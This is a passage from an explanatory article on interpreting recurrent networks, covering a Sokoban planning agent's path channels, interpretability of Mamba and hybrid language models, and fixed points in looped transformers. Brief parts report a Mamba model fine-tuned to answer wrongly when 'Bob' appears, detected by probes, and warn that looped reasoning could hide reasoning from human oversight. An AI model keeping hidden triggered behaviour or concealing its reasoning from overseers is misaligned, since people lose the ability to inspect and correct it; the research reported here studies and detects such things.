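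For other purposes, the standard is too strict. The running-maximum subcircuit is enough to predict the effect of a specific intervention. If we set unit 4 to zero just after a new maximum arrives, unit 2 should never record that number. In the table, zeroing unit 4 after the 1.2 would leave unit 2 at 0.5. Doing the same after the −0.3 should change nothing, because unit 4 is already at zero. An analyst can test these predictions in the trained network without knowing what the other 11 units do. Langdon and Engel's latent circuit similarly predicted the effects of changing connections, and the partial account of a planning agent in the next section is also enough for successful interventions.

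An explanation can also meet the standard without anyone understanding the network. ARC's method for random MLPs predicts their average output very well, but these networks have learned no algorithm that a person could describe. ARC accepts that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. It aims for an algorithm that uses the explanation. In *AlgZoo*, ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but "perhaps not" interpretability.

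It's also unclear how often anyone can meet the standard. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) conjectures that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it is given the history of how training selected the weights. If so, it should be possible to estimate how often one chess network beats another without playing a game. The training history matters because, ARC argues, someone could scramble a network's weights so thoroughly that analysing them would be hopeless. In the same 2026 account of its research, an ARC member writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use learned structure. A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises another difficulty, which is that an explanation of limited length would have to include hidden dangerous behaviour that contributes nothing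 to the network's ordinary performance, without also describing every other irrelevant detail.

The evidence an explanation needs therefore depends on its claim. To show that two units hold a running maximum, an analyst needs to demonstrate that those units behave as predicted, including under intervention. An analyst who says that a network is fully understood, or that it almost never fails, should be able to say how often it does fail. Comparison with sampling gives a graded score, so it is useful even when an explanation falls short. Reporting that an account predicts accuracy about as well as 33 random tests, or 10,000, is more informative than calling it partial. Accuracy is still only one number, and two networks with equal accuracy may fail on different inputs. ARC's full statement of the principle therefore requires the estimator to answer many randomly chosen questions about the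 network, which also stops an explanation from passing by simply including the answer.

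## Worked case: a network that plans moves in Sokoban

The Sokoban agent has about 1.29 million parameters, roughly 3,000 times as many as the RNN that ARC tried and failed to explain fully. No one has deduced the agent's accuracy from its weights, but researchers have found where it stores its plan, which connections build the plan, and how to intervene to change it.

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels used here have four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 grid with walls around the edge. In training, the agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost 0.1 for every step.

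Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) designed the network, a deep repeated ConvLSTM, in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose state is a stack of grids. Each of the network's three layers has 32 such grids, called channels, with one value per square of the board. The network computes each value mainly from the 3×3 patch of squares around it in other channels, using a small block of weights, called a kernel, that is the same for every square. The three layers run in sequence three times per move, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each pass is called a tick, and the state carries over from one move to the next. Training was model-free, so the network received observations and rewards but not the rules of the game or a search procedure.

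### Evidence from behaviour and probes

Guez and colleagues made trained agents wait for up to ten steps before their first move. This raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, as expected if the network used the time to plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and found a gain of 4.7 percentage points from six waiting steps. On levels that this copy solved only with the extra time, its usual mistake without it was to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

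The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, mostly within the first five steps of a level, although each step reduces its reward. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about 75% of these early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced circles with waits of the same length, the agent went on to make the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The circles therefore seem to help mostly by giving the agent more time to compute.

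In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan itself using linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Giving a probe the surrounding 3×3 patch of activations barely helped, so the information about a square is in the activations at that square's position. The predictions improved over 15 extra ticks while the agent waited. Drawn as arrows on the board, they often formed paths that grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time.

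Bush and colleagues then added the probes' vectors to the state to make the agent take a longer route than it normally would, or push a box along one. In tests on 200 versions of handcrafted levels, this worked in 90% to 99% of cases for the agent's route and 56% to 81% for a box's route, depending on the layer. Random vectors of similar size averaged at most 34%.

Steering with probes was less reliable on hard levels. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues redirected a box 49.3% of the time on average. The rate was 82.5% when they counted success in any of the three alternative directions, which allows for the agent's tendency not to make pushes that would obviously trap a box. The corresponding rates for redirecting the agent's own movement were 7.1% and 20.7%.

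### Path channels

A probe shows that the plan is present, but not how the network computes it. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went on to inspect all 96 channels and the kernels between them.

| Group | Channels | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Direction in which a box will leave a square |
| Agent movement | 10 | Direction in which the agent will leave a square |
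| Combined path | 29 | Several directions together |
| Next action at the agent's square | 4 | One channel per direction |
| Next action across the whole board | 4 | One channel per direction |
| Entities | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. A strong activation in a box-right channel at some square means the agent will push a box right from that square. A route is a chain of such squares, so a longer route uses more squares but needs no extra memory at any of them.

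Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. To handle this, the network represents moves in roughly the next 10 steps in short-term channels and moves 10 to 50 steps ahead in long-term channels. It keeps the later move in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term one after the first box has left the square.

To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues predicted each channel's activations from the board and the agent's future moves. The correlation averaged 0.66 for box-movement channels, but 0.21 when the prediction used only the board. For the unlabelled channels, it was 0.40 using both the board and the future moves.

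### How the kernels build a plan

The following simplified update shows the main connections. It leaves out the gates, the separate layers and the fact that many channels are shifted by a square or two relative to the board. Let $R(x,y)$ and $D(x,y)$ be the activations of the box-right and box-down channels in column $x$ and row $y$, with rows counted downwards. Then

$$R(x,y) \leftarrow \phi\big(s\,R(x,y) + a\,[R(x-1,y) + R(x+1,y)] + b\,[D(x,y-1) + D(x+1,y)] - c\,D(x,y) + E(x,y)\big),$$

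where $\phi$ is a squashing function such as tanh and $s$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive.

The term $E$ comes from the board and starts the plan by activating squares that lead away from a box or towards a target. The terms with $a$ extend a route in a straight line, forwards from the square on the left and backwards from the square on the right. The terms with $b$ add turns. For example, a box pushed down to $(x,y)$ from the square above can then go right. The turn weights are smaller than the straight ones, so routes usually turn only where they can't continue straight.

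A route stops extending at obstacles and at the target because $E$ is negative there. The straight kernels have both positive and negative values, so a route that runs into a wall loses activation from the wall back towards its start, and an alternative route can replace it. *Interpreting learned search* compares this to backtracking in a classical search.

Finally, the term with $c$ makes directions compete at each square, like the two mutually inhibiting units in the first section. Only the short-term channels compete this way, so a move stored for later is not suppressed.

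### One short plan

Suppose that a box on open floor has to move two squares down and two squares right.

| A (box) | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F |
| G | H | I (target) |

It can go down through D and G and then right through H, or right through B and C and then down through F. An idealised run has three stages.

| Stage | Active in box-down | Active in box-right |
|---|---|---|
| The board starts the plan | A, F | A, H |
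| Each piece grows by one square | A, D, C, F | A, B, G, H |
| Down wins at A | A, D | G, H |

At first, the box activates both directions at A. The target activates "down" at F and "right" at H, the squares from which a single push would put the box on the target. One extension then joins these pieces into two complete routes. At A the two directions inhibit each other, and "down" wins because its connection to itself is slightly stronger. "Right" fades at A, and then the rest of its route fades too. If there were a wall at C, negative activation would spread from C to B and A, and the route through D would win regardless of the self-connections.

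Taufeeque and colleagues ran the real network on a level with two equally good routes like these. Both routes were partly visible during the first move, and the conflict at the box's square was over by the end of the second move. When they set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

The agent has to stand directly above a box to push it down, so another kernel copies the box-down route into an agent-down channel one square higher. The next-action channels then pick out the move at the agent's current square and spread it across the board for the output layer to read.

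This mechanism also suggests why waiting helps. Each convolution moves information by only one square, so the network needs several moves' worth of computation to join the two ends of a long route.

### Testing the account

If the path channels hold the plan, removing what they have stored should do more damage than doing the same to other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the activations of a group of channels, for one step, with those the network computes from the previous observation when it starts from an empty state. This removes anything built up over earlier moves but keeps whatever a single step can compute.

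| Channels replaced | Drop in solve rate | Levels still solved |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% | about 32% |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% | about 45% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% | about 69% |

The drops are percentages of the intact network's 76.6% solve rate on these medium-difficulty levels, not percentage points. (Elsewhere the paper gives a drop of 100% for an ablation that left no levels solved.) The comparison between the two groups of 37 is the most useful, because the number of channels can't explain the difference. The other channels evidently store something too.

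A second experiment used the labels to change the agent's next move. The scores below are the share of 10,000 transitions in which this worked for at least one alternative move.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action across the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next action at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
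| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are expected because those channels sit just before the output. For boxes, the channels beat the probe by less than four points, and each score has an error margin of over two points. For the agent, the channels' advantage is large, even though the test included moments when the agent was pushing a box and the agent channels had no influence.

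To test the pruning mechanism, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative activation at a wall positive, and the network tried to route a box through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change stopped a neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure partly to competition between directions, which also produces negative values in the short-term channels.

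### Does the network evaluate its plans?

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the strength of a route's activation to a value function, which scores options in classical search. To find out what this strength measures, they started the network with two partly built routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route was missing two squares, the network chose the longer one, which reached the target with a stronger activation. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. The network therefore doesn't compare lengths, and it usually finds short routes only because they tend to connect first.

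This differs slightly from the training reward, which penalised every step. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Whether the term fits depends on whether competition between activations counts as evaluating plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of each plan's value, didn't find one, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search by generating several plans and choosing the best. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the later work, calls the algorithm "planning-like", and its abstract doesn't mention a value function.

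### Larger levels and other seeds

Understanding the weights should also help us repair the network where it fails. The output layer accepts only 10×10 grids, but the layers before it can run on a grid of any size, so for larger levels a small probe reads the next action from the last of these layers. With the probe, the network solved the 20×20 version of a level that requires backtracking but failed on the 30×30 and 40×40 versions. Its plan faded as the routes grew longer.

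Multiplying the hidden-state update kernels by 1.2 sustained the plan, and the network solved the 40×40 level. At a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere became chaotic.

The one-unit memory suggests a reason. If each extension passed on 90% of the activation, only about 4% would remain after 30 squares. Scaling by 1.2 would raise the 90% to 108%, above the threshold where a signal can sustain itself. Scaling by 1.4 would raise it to 126%, so wrong routes could sustain themselves too. These percentages are illustrative, but the three outcomes fit the pattern.

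Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random seeds and labelled their channels automatically. All four had similar extension kernels and both short- and long-term path channels, with 21 to 28 channels for box movement and 6 to 8 for agent movement. Most also showed the competition between directions. This is good evidence that training repeatedly produces the same structure in this architecture, although the comparison covered channels and kernels, not interventions.

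### What is still unexplained

The 21 unlabelled channels sometimes matter, apparently more on difficult levels. Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that these channels affect moves only through the short-term path channels, but don't know what the unlabelled channels compute. They also can't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, which it sometimes does to save steps. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. Plans also tend to grow towards boxes and targets up to 10 or 15 squares away, and the mechanism is unknown.

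Even in the explained part of the network, the extension pattern is clear in the average over many kernels, but most individual kernels between box-down channels don't show it. The average describes their combined effect without explaining what each kernel contributes.

### Why this graph was readable

Each layer holds 3,200 values, 32 for each of 100 squares. Connecting every value in one layer to every value in the next would take about 10 million weights for a single gate. The convolution uses only 9,216, because it applies the same 1,024 kernels (32 × 32), each with nine weights, at every square. An explanation of one kernel therefore covers the whole board, apart from effects at the edges.

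The architecture also gives every unit a known position. A weight from a unit to its neighbour on the right is easy to interpret because pushes in Sokoban move boxes by one square and the rules are the same on every square. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, the study that led to the Sokoban work, found a similarly interpretable method in a smaller convolutional network. That network spreads negative values from dead ends until only the path remains.

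An ordinary RNN has neither advantage. If it represented the same plan, the value for each square could be spread over hundreds of units, and the weight matrix would not show which squares were neighbours. An analyst would first have to find a direction in state space for each combination of square and move, for example with probes, and then calculate the connections between those directions, as Langdon and Engel did with $Q^\top W Q$. If the task treats all squares alike, averaging these connections over pairs of neighbouring squares might reveal an extension rule that no single weight shows.

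A network without shared convolutional weights may not learn a planning algorithm at all. Guez and colleagues replaced the ConvLSTM layers with ordinary LSTM layers, and the new network solved 74% of the easiest set of levels, compared with 99% for the original. A fully connected LSTM also gained nothing from extra waiting steps. The shared weights probably made the planning algorithm easier to learn as well as to read, so an analyst who finds no path channels in an ordinary network can't assume that it contains the same plan in a form that is harder to read.

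## Recurrent language models and looped transformers

The Sokoban agent is recurrent both from move to move and within each move. Recurrent language models usually have only one of these two kinds of recurrence. State-space models such as Mamba and related designs such as RWKV are recurrent from token to token, while looped transformers repeat their layers on the same text. Fixed points have very different interpretations in the two cases.

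### One resting state per input

A layer of a state-space model carries its state from token to token by the rule

$$h(t+1) = A(x_t)\,h(t) + B(x_t)\,x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$. The matrices depend on the input but not on the state. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, set out Mamba's version, in which $A$ is diagonal. Each entry of the state therefore evolves separately, with a multiplier

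$$a = e^{-c\,\Delta}.$$

Here $c$ is a positive learned constant and $\Delta$ is a positive gate value that the layer computes from its current input, so $a$ lies between 0 and 1.

If the input stays constant, so do $a$ and the amount $b$ that the layer adds at each step. A fixed point has to satisfy $h = ah + b$, and the only solution is $h^* = b/(1-a)$. Any displacement from it shrinks by the factor $a$ at every step. There is one attractor per constant input, whatever the weights, so the layer can't store a bit the way the tanh unit with a self-weight of 2 does. Stacking layers doesn't change this. If the same token repeats forever, the first layer settles, then the second layer's input stops changing and it settles too, and so on up the stack. (When the model generates text, each output token becomes the next input, and that outer loop could still have several attractors.)

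Memory lies in the decay rates instead. Between steps $s$ and $t$, an entry keeps a fraction

$$\exp\Big(-c\sum_{j=s}^{t-1}\Delta_j\Big)$$

of its old content. With $c = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.001$ at every token, 90% is left after 100 tokens. With $\Delta = 0.1$, less than 0.01% is left. A layer can therefore remember a name by using a large $\Delta$ when the name arrives and a small one for the tokens that follow. If $\Delta$ could reach zero, every state would be a fixed point, so on tokens that it ignores the layer behaves like an approximate line attractor. A fixed-point search would return the single resting state and miss all of this. It is more useful to record the gates along real text.

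Some newer models don't have a diagonal $A$. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in the Qwen3.5 models, stores a matrix $S$ and updates it by

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top,$$

where $k_t$ is a key and $v_t$ the value to store under it. If $k_t$ has length 1 and both gates are between 0 and 1, content stored along $k_t$ shrinks by $\alpha_t(1-\beta_t)$ and everything else by $\alpha_t$. A constant input still gives one resting state, but how fast something fades now depends on how closely later keys match its own. An analyst can no longer assign each entry its own lifetime.

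### Transformer methods on Mamba and RWKV

In 2024 several groups applied methods developed for transformers to these models, mostly with success. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, steered models by adding a vector to their activations, computed from contrasting examples of a behaviour. In Mamba 2.8b this changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of similar size, and it had very little effect on sycophancy and refusal. Adding a vector to the recurrent state also worked. Doing both at once had a slightly larger effect than either alone, but smaller than the sum of the two, perhaps because changing the activations already changes the state.

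Their probing result carried over more cleanly. They fine-tuned Mamba to give wrong answers whenever the prompt contained "Bob", and linear probes trained only on prompts without "Bob" could still recover the right answers from its activations.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) compared Mamba-2.8b with the transformer Pythia-2.8b. Activation patching showed that the same two places were important in both models, the last token of the subject in early and middle layers and the last token of the prompt in later layers. A rank-one update to one weight matrix could insert a false fact, as in transformers. But in the transformer one type of component matters only at the earlier place, and Mamba had no equivalent. Methods that block attention between chosen tokens were also harder to adapt to Mamba.

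Ensign and Garriga-Alonso looked for a circuit in Mamba-370m. They gave the model sentences that mention three friends and then repeat two of the names, and it had to complete each sentence with the third. Layer 39 of 48 stood out in every test. When they restored the flow of information between tokens one layer at a time until the model could do the task again, layer 39 was always the first they had to restore. Each Mamba layer has a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens just before the state-space update. In layer 39, this convolution moved each name forward by one position, and they didn't know why.

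The later paper *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) suggests a reason. It examined models trained to recall the value that followed a given key, and found that their convolutions kept values in place and shifted keys forward by one token. Each update can only store what is present at one position, so the layer has to bring two neighbouring tokens together before it can link them. Layer 39 may be linking each name to the token after it, but this is a guess.

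### Current state-space and hybrid models

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which decompose activations into a large dictionary of features, and found that nearly every feature of a small Mamba had a counterpart in a small Pythia. However, the Pythia dictionary was almost three times as large, which makes matches easier to find, and similar features don't guarantee similar circuits.

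Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, give a stronger reason for caution. In Mamba models, $\Delta$ is unusually large at boundary tokens such as the start of the text. Picking the units where this effect is largest identified the parts responsible in Mamba-1, where each channel has its own gate, but not in Mamba-2, where channels share gates in groups called heads. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, ablating a different set of heads, only 13 of which were among the 254 originally selected, did at least as much damage. Changing the gates of the selected heads raised the loss by at most 0.16 nats (natural-log units), while suppressing the same heads' outputs raised it by 1.5 to 7.3. So the heads matter, but apparently not because of the gating used to select them. These tests scored only the first eight tokens of a text and the positions before newlines, so they may understate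 the importance of gates that preserve information for longer.

*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) works directly on the state, using a sparse autoencoder whose features have the same shape as the matrix $k_t v_t^\top$ that Gated DeltaNet writes at each token, so a feature can replace a write. At 92.4% of positions in a small Qwen3.5 model, replacing the write kept the output closer to the original than deleting it did, though deletion is an easy baseline to beat. In a more demanding test, Young predicted how much a small addition to the state would change a given token's score later on. The formula multiplies the forget gates in between, how strongly the later query reads the addition, and how closely the result matches the token's output vector. It explained a median of 98% of the variance across eight features. But the formula failed on Mamba-2, replacement did no better than chance in a larger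 Qwen model, and dictionaries trained from different seeds shared fewer than 1% of their features.

Many recent models are hybrids that combine recurrent layers with a few attention layers. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) studied how the two kinds of layer divide the work when a question takes two steps. If a prompt says that the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the office, the model has to find "Alice" before "office". They copied the state at the final token from this prompt into another prompt with different facts, and recorded which place became more likely.

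| What the copied state carries | Place it should favour in the second prompt |
|---|---|
| The finished answer | Office |
| The name Alice | Garden, where Alice now is |
| The position of the fact in the list | Kitchen, now at that position |
| None of these | Hall, used as the baseline |

In Nemotron-H, the preference for the garden grew until layer 40, the last attention layer, after which the model preferred the office. Only four of the 28 layers that move information between tokens are attention layers, yet 95% of the rise in the finished answer occurred across those four. Kale and colleagues also replaced the outputs of selected recurrent layers in four hybrids with outputs from a prompt about Bob. In all four, part of the lookup moved from Alice's place to Bob's. The recurrent layers therefore carry the name to an attention layer, which uses it to find the answer.

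The division has exceptions. In four of seven hybrids, writing a different fact into the memory of recurrent layers that come after the last attention layer multiplied the odds of that fact being the answer by 1.3 to 2.7. Neither architecture nor training explained which hybrids showed this effect. Every replacement value came from the same model on a matched prompt, which avoids many of the unnatural states that zeroing produces.

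### Loops that settle into a cycle

In a looped transformer, time is the number of passes through the block. The state is the residual stream, a set of vectors, one per token, that every layer reads and updates. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied four such models in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*.

| Model | Parameters | Layers in the loop | Loops in training | Input added again at each loop | Settles |
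|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | 1.4 billion | 24 | 4 | No | No |
| Huginn-0125 | 3.5 billion | 4 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 1 billion | 6 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae | 770 million | 6 | 8 | Yes | Yes |

They ran each model for 128 loops on 256 grade-school maths problems. For every layer, they measured the distance between its output at each loop and its output at loop 128. This distance is always zero at loop 128, so the evidence for a fixed point is an early fall. In three models the distance fell within a few loops, while Ouro's outputs kept drifting.

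Comparing each layer only with itself is essential, because different layers settle at different points. Suppose that the loop applies layers $B_1, \dots, B_k$ in order and that a state $X$ comes back unchanged. Let $Y = B_1(X)$. Starting from $Y$, the remaining layers lead back to $X$, and then $B_1$ gives $Y$ again. So $Y$ is a fixed point of the same loop entered one layer later, and the argument repeats for every layer. Two one-number layers show the result:

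$$B_1(x) = 0.5x + 1, \qquad B_2(x) = 0.5x.$$

| Loop | After $B_1$ | After $B_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.250 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 1.313 | 0.656 |
| Limit | 1.333 | 0.667 |

The state keeps changing from layer to layer, but each pass through the loop comes to repeat the previous one, so comparing successive layers would wrongly suggest that the network hadn't settled. Blayney and colleagues also prove that a layer's attention pattern changes little from one loop to the next once its input has nearly stopped changing between loops, and they observe this in the models.

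A few tokens behave differently, such as by circling with a period of several loops. These made up about 0.02% of tokens in Huginn, or 0.14% after a long prompt describing the assistant's character. The figures depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues set by eye, but such tokens were rare at every setting they tried.

Adding the input again at each loop seems to make most of these models settle. Without it, each loop only adds the layers' outputs to the residual stream, so the linear part of the update has a multiplier of exactly 1, the border between decay and growth. A learned mixture of state and input can bring the multiplier below 1. For the retrofitted Llama, the largest eigenvalue of this linear part had magnitude 0.48. This calculation leaves out the attention and feedforward layers, so it can't prove stability alone. Blayney and colleagues therefore trained small Parcae-style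 models with the multiplier fixed at different values. The model with a multiplier of 0.25 remained stable far beyond the 16 loops used in training, while with 1.0 the state kept growing and predictions got worse.

Re-adding the input also makes the point where the state settles depend on the text, much as in the state-space layer, so that point can encode the answer. If the loop always settled at the same point, its final state would hold no information about the question.

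### Stages that repeat in every loop

Ordinary transformers tend to work in stages. Some layers mainly mix information between tokens, middle layers hold representations useful for many tasks, and late layers refine the next-token prediction. Blayney and colleagues measured mixing by how widely each token spreads its attention, on a scale from 0 (all on one token) to 1 (evenly over all earlier tokens). In most of the looped models, each pass through the block repeated a mixing pattern like an ordinary transformer's.

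This isn't surprising for the retrofitted Llama, which started as an ordinary Llama. Its unlooped first and last layers handle the early and late stages, and the loop repeats the middle ones. Ouro and Parcae are better evidence because they learned their stages while training with loops. Ouro's profile resembles Llama's, and Parcae's resembles that of a matched model trained with a single pass. Huginn's profile doesn't resemble that of any known ordinary model, which Blayney and colleagues attribute to Huginn normalising the residual stream at every layer. A mixing profile is a coarse measure, though, and two models with the same profile could compute quite different things.

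The stages also drifted in Ouro when it ran for more loops than in training, and earlier work had found that its performance drops with the extra loops. Huginn's performance holds steady or improves. An analysis of Ouro at four loops may therefore not describe it at eight.

These results may not apply to the newest designs. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a 20-billion-parameter model with only two loops, which applies each layer twice before moving to the next. The computation never returns to an earlier layer, so there is no cycle through the block, and two applications give a layer little chance to settle. It is probably better to analyse such a model as an ordinary deep transformer in which neighbouring layers share weights.

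### Models trained to reach an equilibrium

Some models make the fixed point part of the design. In Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, a transformer first proposes an output vector $y_0$. A smaller network $T$ then refines it towards a solution of

$$y^* = T(y^*, y_0).$$

A numerical solver combines several recent iterates to reach the fixed point $y^*$ faster than plain looping, and stops when the relative change is small enough. Training needs the gradient only at $y^*$, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of iterations. The exact gradient contains the factor $(I - J^\top)^{-1}$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of $T$ at $y^*$, but Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad replace this factor with the identity matrix to save computation. For a single variable with slope 0.5, that would halve the gradient. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's 770-million-parameter model outperformed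 an ordinary transformer that had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on twice as much data.

This should make the network easier to analyse, because the object to study is known in advance. Earlier deep equilibrium models solve for a hidden state and usually start from zero, whereas here every iterate is an output vector that can be decoded into words. But during training the first proposal moved closer to the equilibrium, until removing the solver made little difference because most of the computation had shifted to the ordinary transformer that makes the proposal. Studying only the fixed point would therefore show the result of the computation but very little of how the network reaches it.

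### When looped reasoning is finished

A model that stops when its state stops moving may run for longer than it needs to. In October 2026, Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, traced much of the delay to slow oscillations. Near a fixed point, they split the displacement into an oscillating part $u$ and the rest, $e$:

$$u_{t+1} = S\,u_t, \qquad e_{t+1} = A\,e_t + B\,u_t.$$

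The oscillation drives the rest through $B$, so the rest can't settle faster than the oscillation. If $A$ halves a displacement at every step, $e$ by itself would fall to 1% of its size in seven steps, but it takes about 90 steps when the oscillation driving it shrinks by 5% per step.

They tested this on FPRM, a puzzle-solving network that halts when its state reaches a fixed point. When a run was close to the solution, they reduced or removed the oscillating part once, then let the network continue unchanged. The linear formula predicted the response and the time saved, and the decoded answer stayed the same. Suppressing the oscillation earlier, before the answer had stabilised, made the network less accurate. The oscillation can therefore be part of the computation early in a run and only delay halting later.

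The paper's own network, QRR, has a symmetry that lets each token's state rotate without affecting the output, and its halting test ignores those rotations. On hard Sudoku puzzles, QRR halted after a median of 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM, and 99.9% of its answers were correct when it halted, compared with 91.1% for FPRM. On mazes with a single solution, QRR's median was 42 steps and FPRM's was 36. QRR was trained separately, so its early halting doesn't show that FPRM already had the answer at step 27. The intervention on FPRM is better evidence for the claim in the title. All these networks solve puzzles and have between 7 and 27 million parameters, so language models may behave differently.

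### Whether the loops contain readable steps

When a language model reasons in text, people can read the steps, although the text may not reflect everything the model computes. Looping moves some of this reasoning into vectors. Blayney and colleagues warn that people could lose control over the reasoning and the ability to interpret it, and call for more research before large-scale deployment.

The evidence on whether loops correspond to readable steps is mixed. In *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026) found clear structure in simple tasks. Because every loop uses the same weights, the gradient for those weights is a sum with one term per loop. Keeping the terms separate shows which loop a given training example influences. On parity, where the model reports whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, this method recovered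 a finite-state automaton. On Sudoku, it linked the benefit of extra loops to influence on late steps. But step-by-step structure is easy to recognise in parity, which needs only two states. In a language model with 330 million parameters, influence grew geometrically over the loops, which suggests that the loops have different roles but doesn't show what any of them computes.

Decoding the state into words gives less clear results. Huginn's representations became better at predicting the answers to multiple-choice questions for about ten loops and then levelled off. The model could be taking a series of distinct steps or gradually improving one guess. The decoded words also depend on which layer of the loop the analyst decodes. In Ouro, early layers of each later loop move the state away from a form that decodes into the next token, and later layers bring it back. An analyst who decodes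 every layer in sequence could therefore mistake these changes of format for changes in the model's prediction.

Once a model has converged to its cycle, further loops repeat the same computation, so any distinct reasoning steps must come before convergence. To show that a decoded intermediate result is a real step, an analyst would have to replace it with a different one and check that the final answer changes to match. This replacement should last for several loops, because later loops in Ouro can rebuild content removed in a single loop.

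### Treating ordinary layers as time steps

An ordinary transformer also updates its residual stream layer by layer, so one can treat depth as time and look for attractors there too. There is some suggestive evidence for them. When experimenters displaced the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B in its early layers, it tended to move back towards its usual position over the next dozen updates, though it hadn't fully returned by the last layer. It showed no such tendency when displaced halfway through the model or later.

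A return of this kind doesn't require an attractor. Suppose layer $\ell$ computes $0.5x + c_\ell$, with a different $c_\ell$ in each layer. Each layer halves any displacement, so the state returns to its usual path, but it has no fixed state to settle into. A fixed point is defined for one map applied repeatedly, whereas an ordinary transformer applies each of its maps once. A few dozen layers are also too few to distinguish a fixed point from a slow drift.

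The choice of measure can also create a false impression of convergence. In many transformers the residual stream grows with depth, so each layer changes its direction less and successive states look increasingly alike. Blayney and colleagues found that in untrained looped models that didn't re-add the input, the angle between states suggested convergence even though the states grew without limit.

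Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, take the analogy furthest. They treat the layers as one dynamical system with outside inputs from other tokens, and fit a linear model to a set of functions of the state. They prove that, under their assumptions, they can recover the eigenvalues of this linear model with enough data. But their definition uses the same map at every layer, and a fit that pools different layers can be misleading. For example, if one layer doubles a number and the next halves it, the number returns to its original value. Fitting a single multiplier to both steps by least squares gives 0.8, which wrongly implies steady decay.

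Dhor and Chen used the same kind of name-completion task as Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, and found that the directions associated with the eigenvalues predicted the effects of ablation better than random directions but worse than ordinary principal components. Their test for whether two models share a mechanism also gave a negative result for two models that had the same architecture but were trained from different seeds. They conclude that the eigenvalues can serve as a fingerprint of a model but not as a readable account of what it computes.
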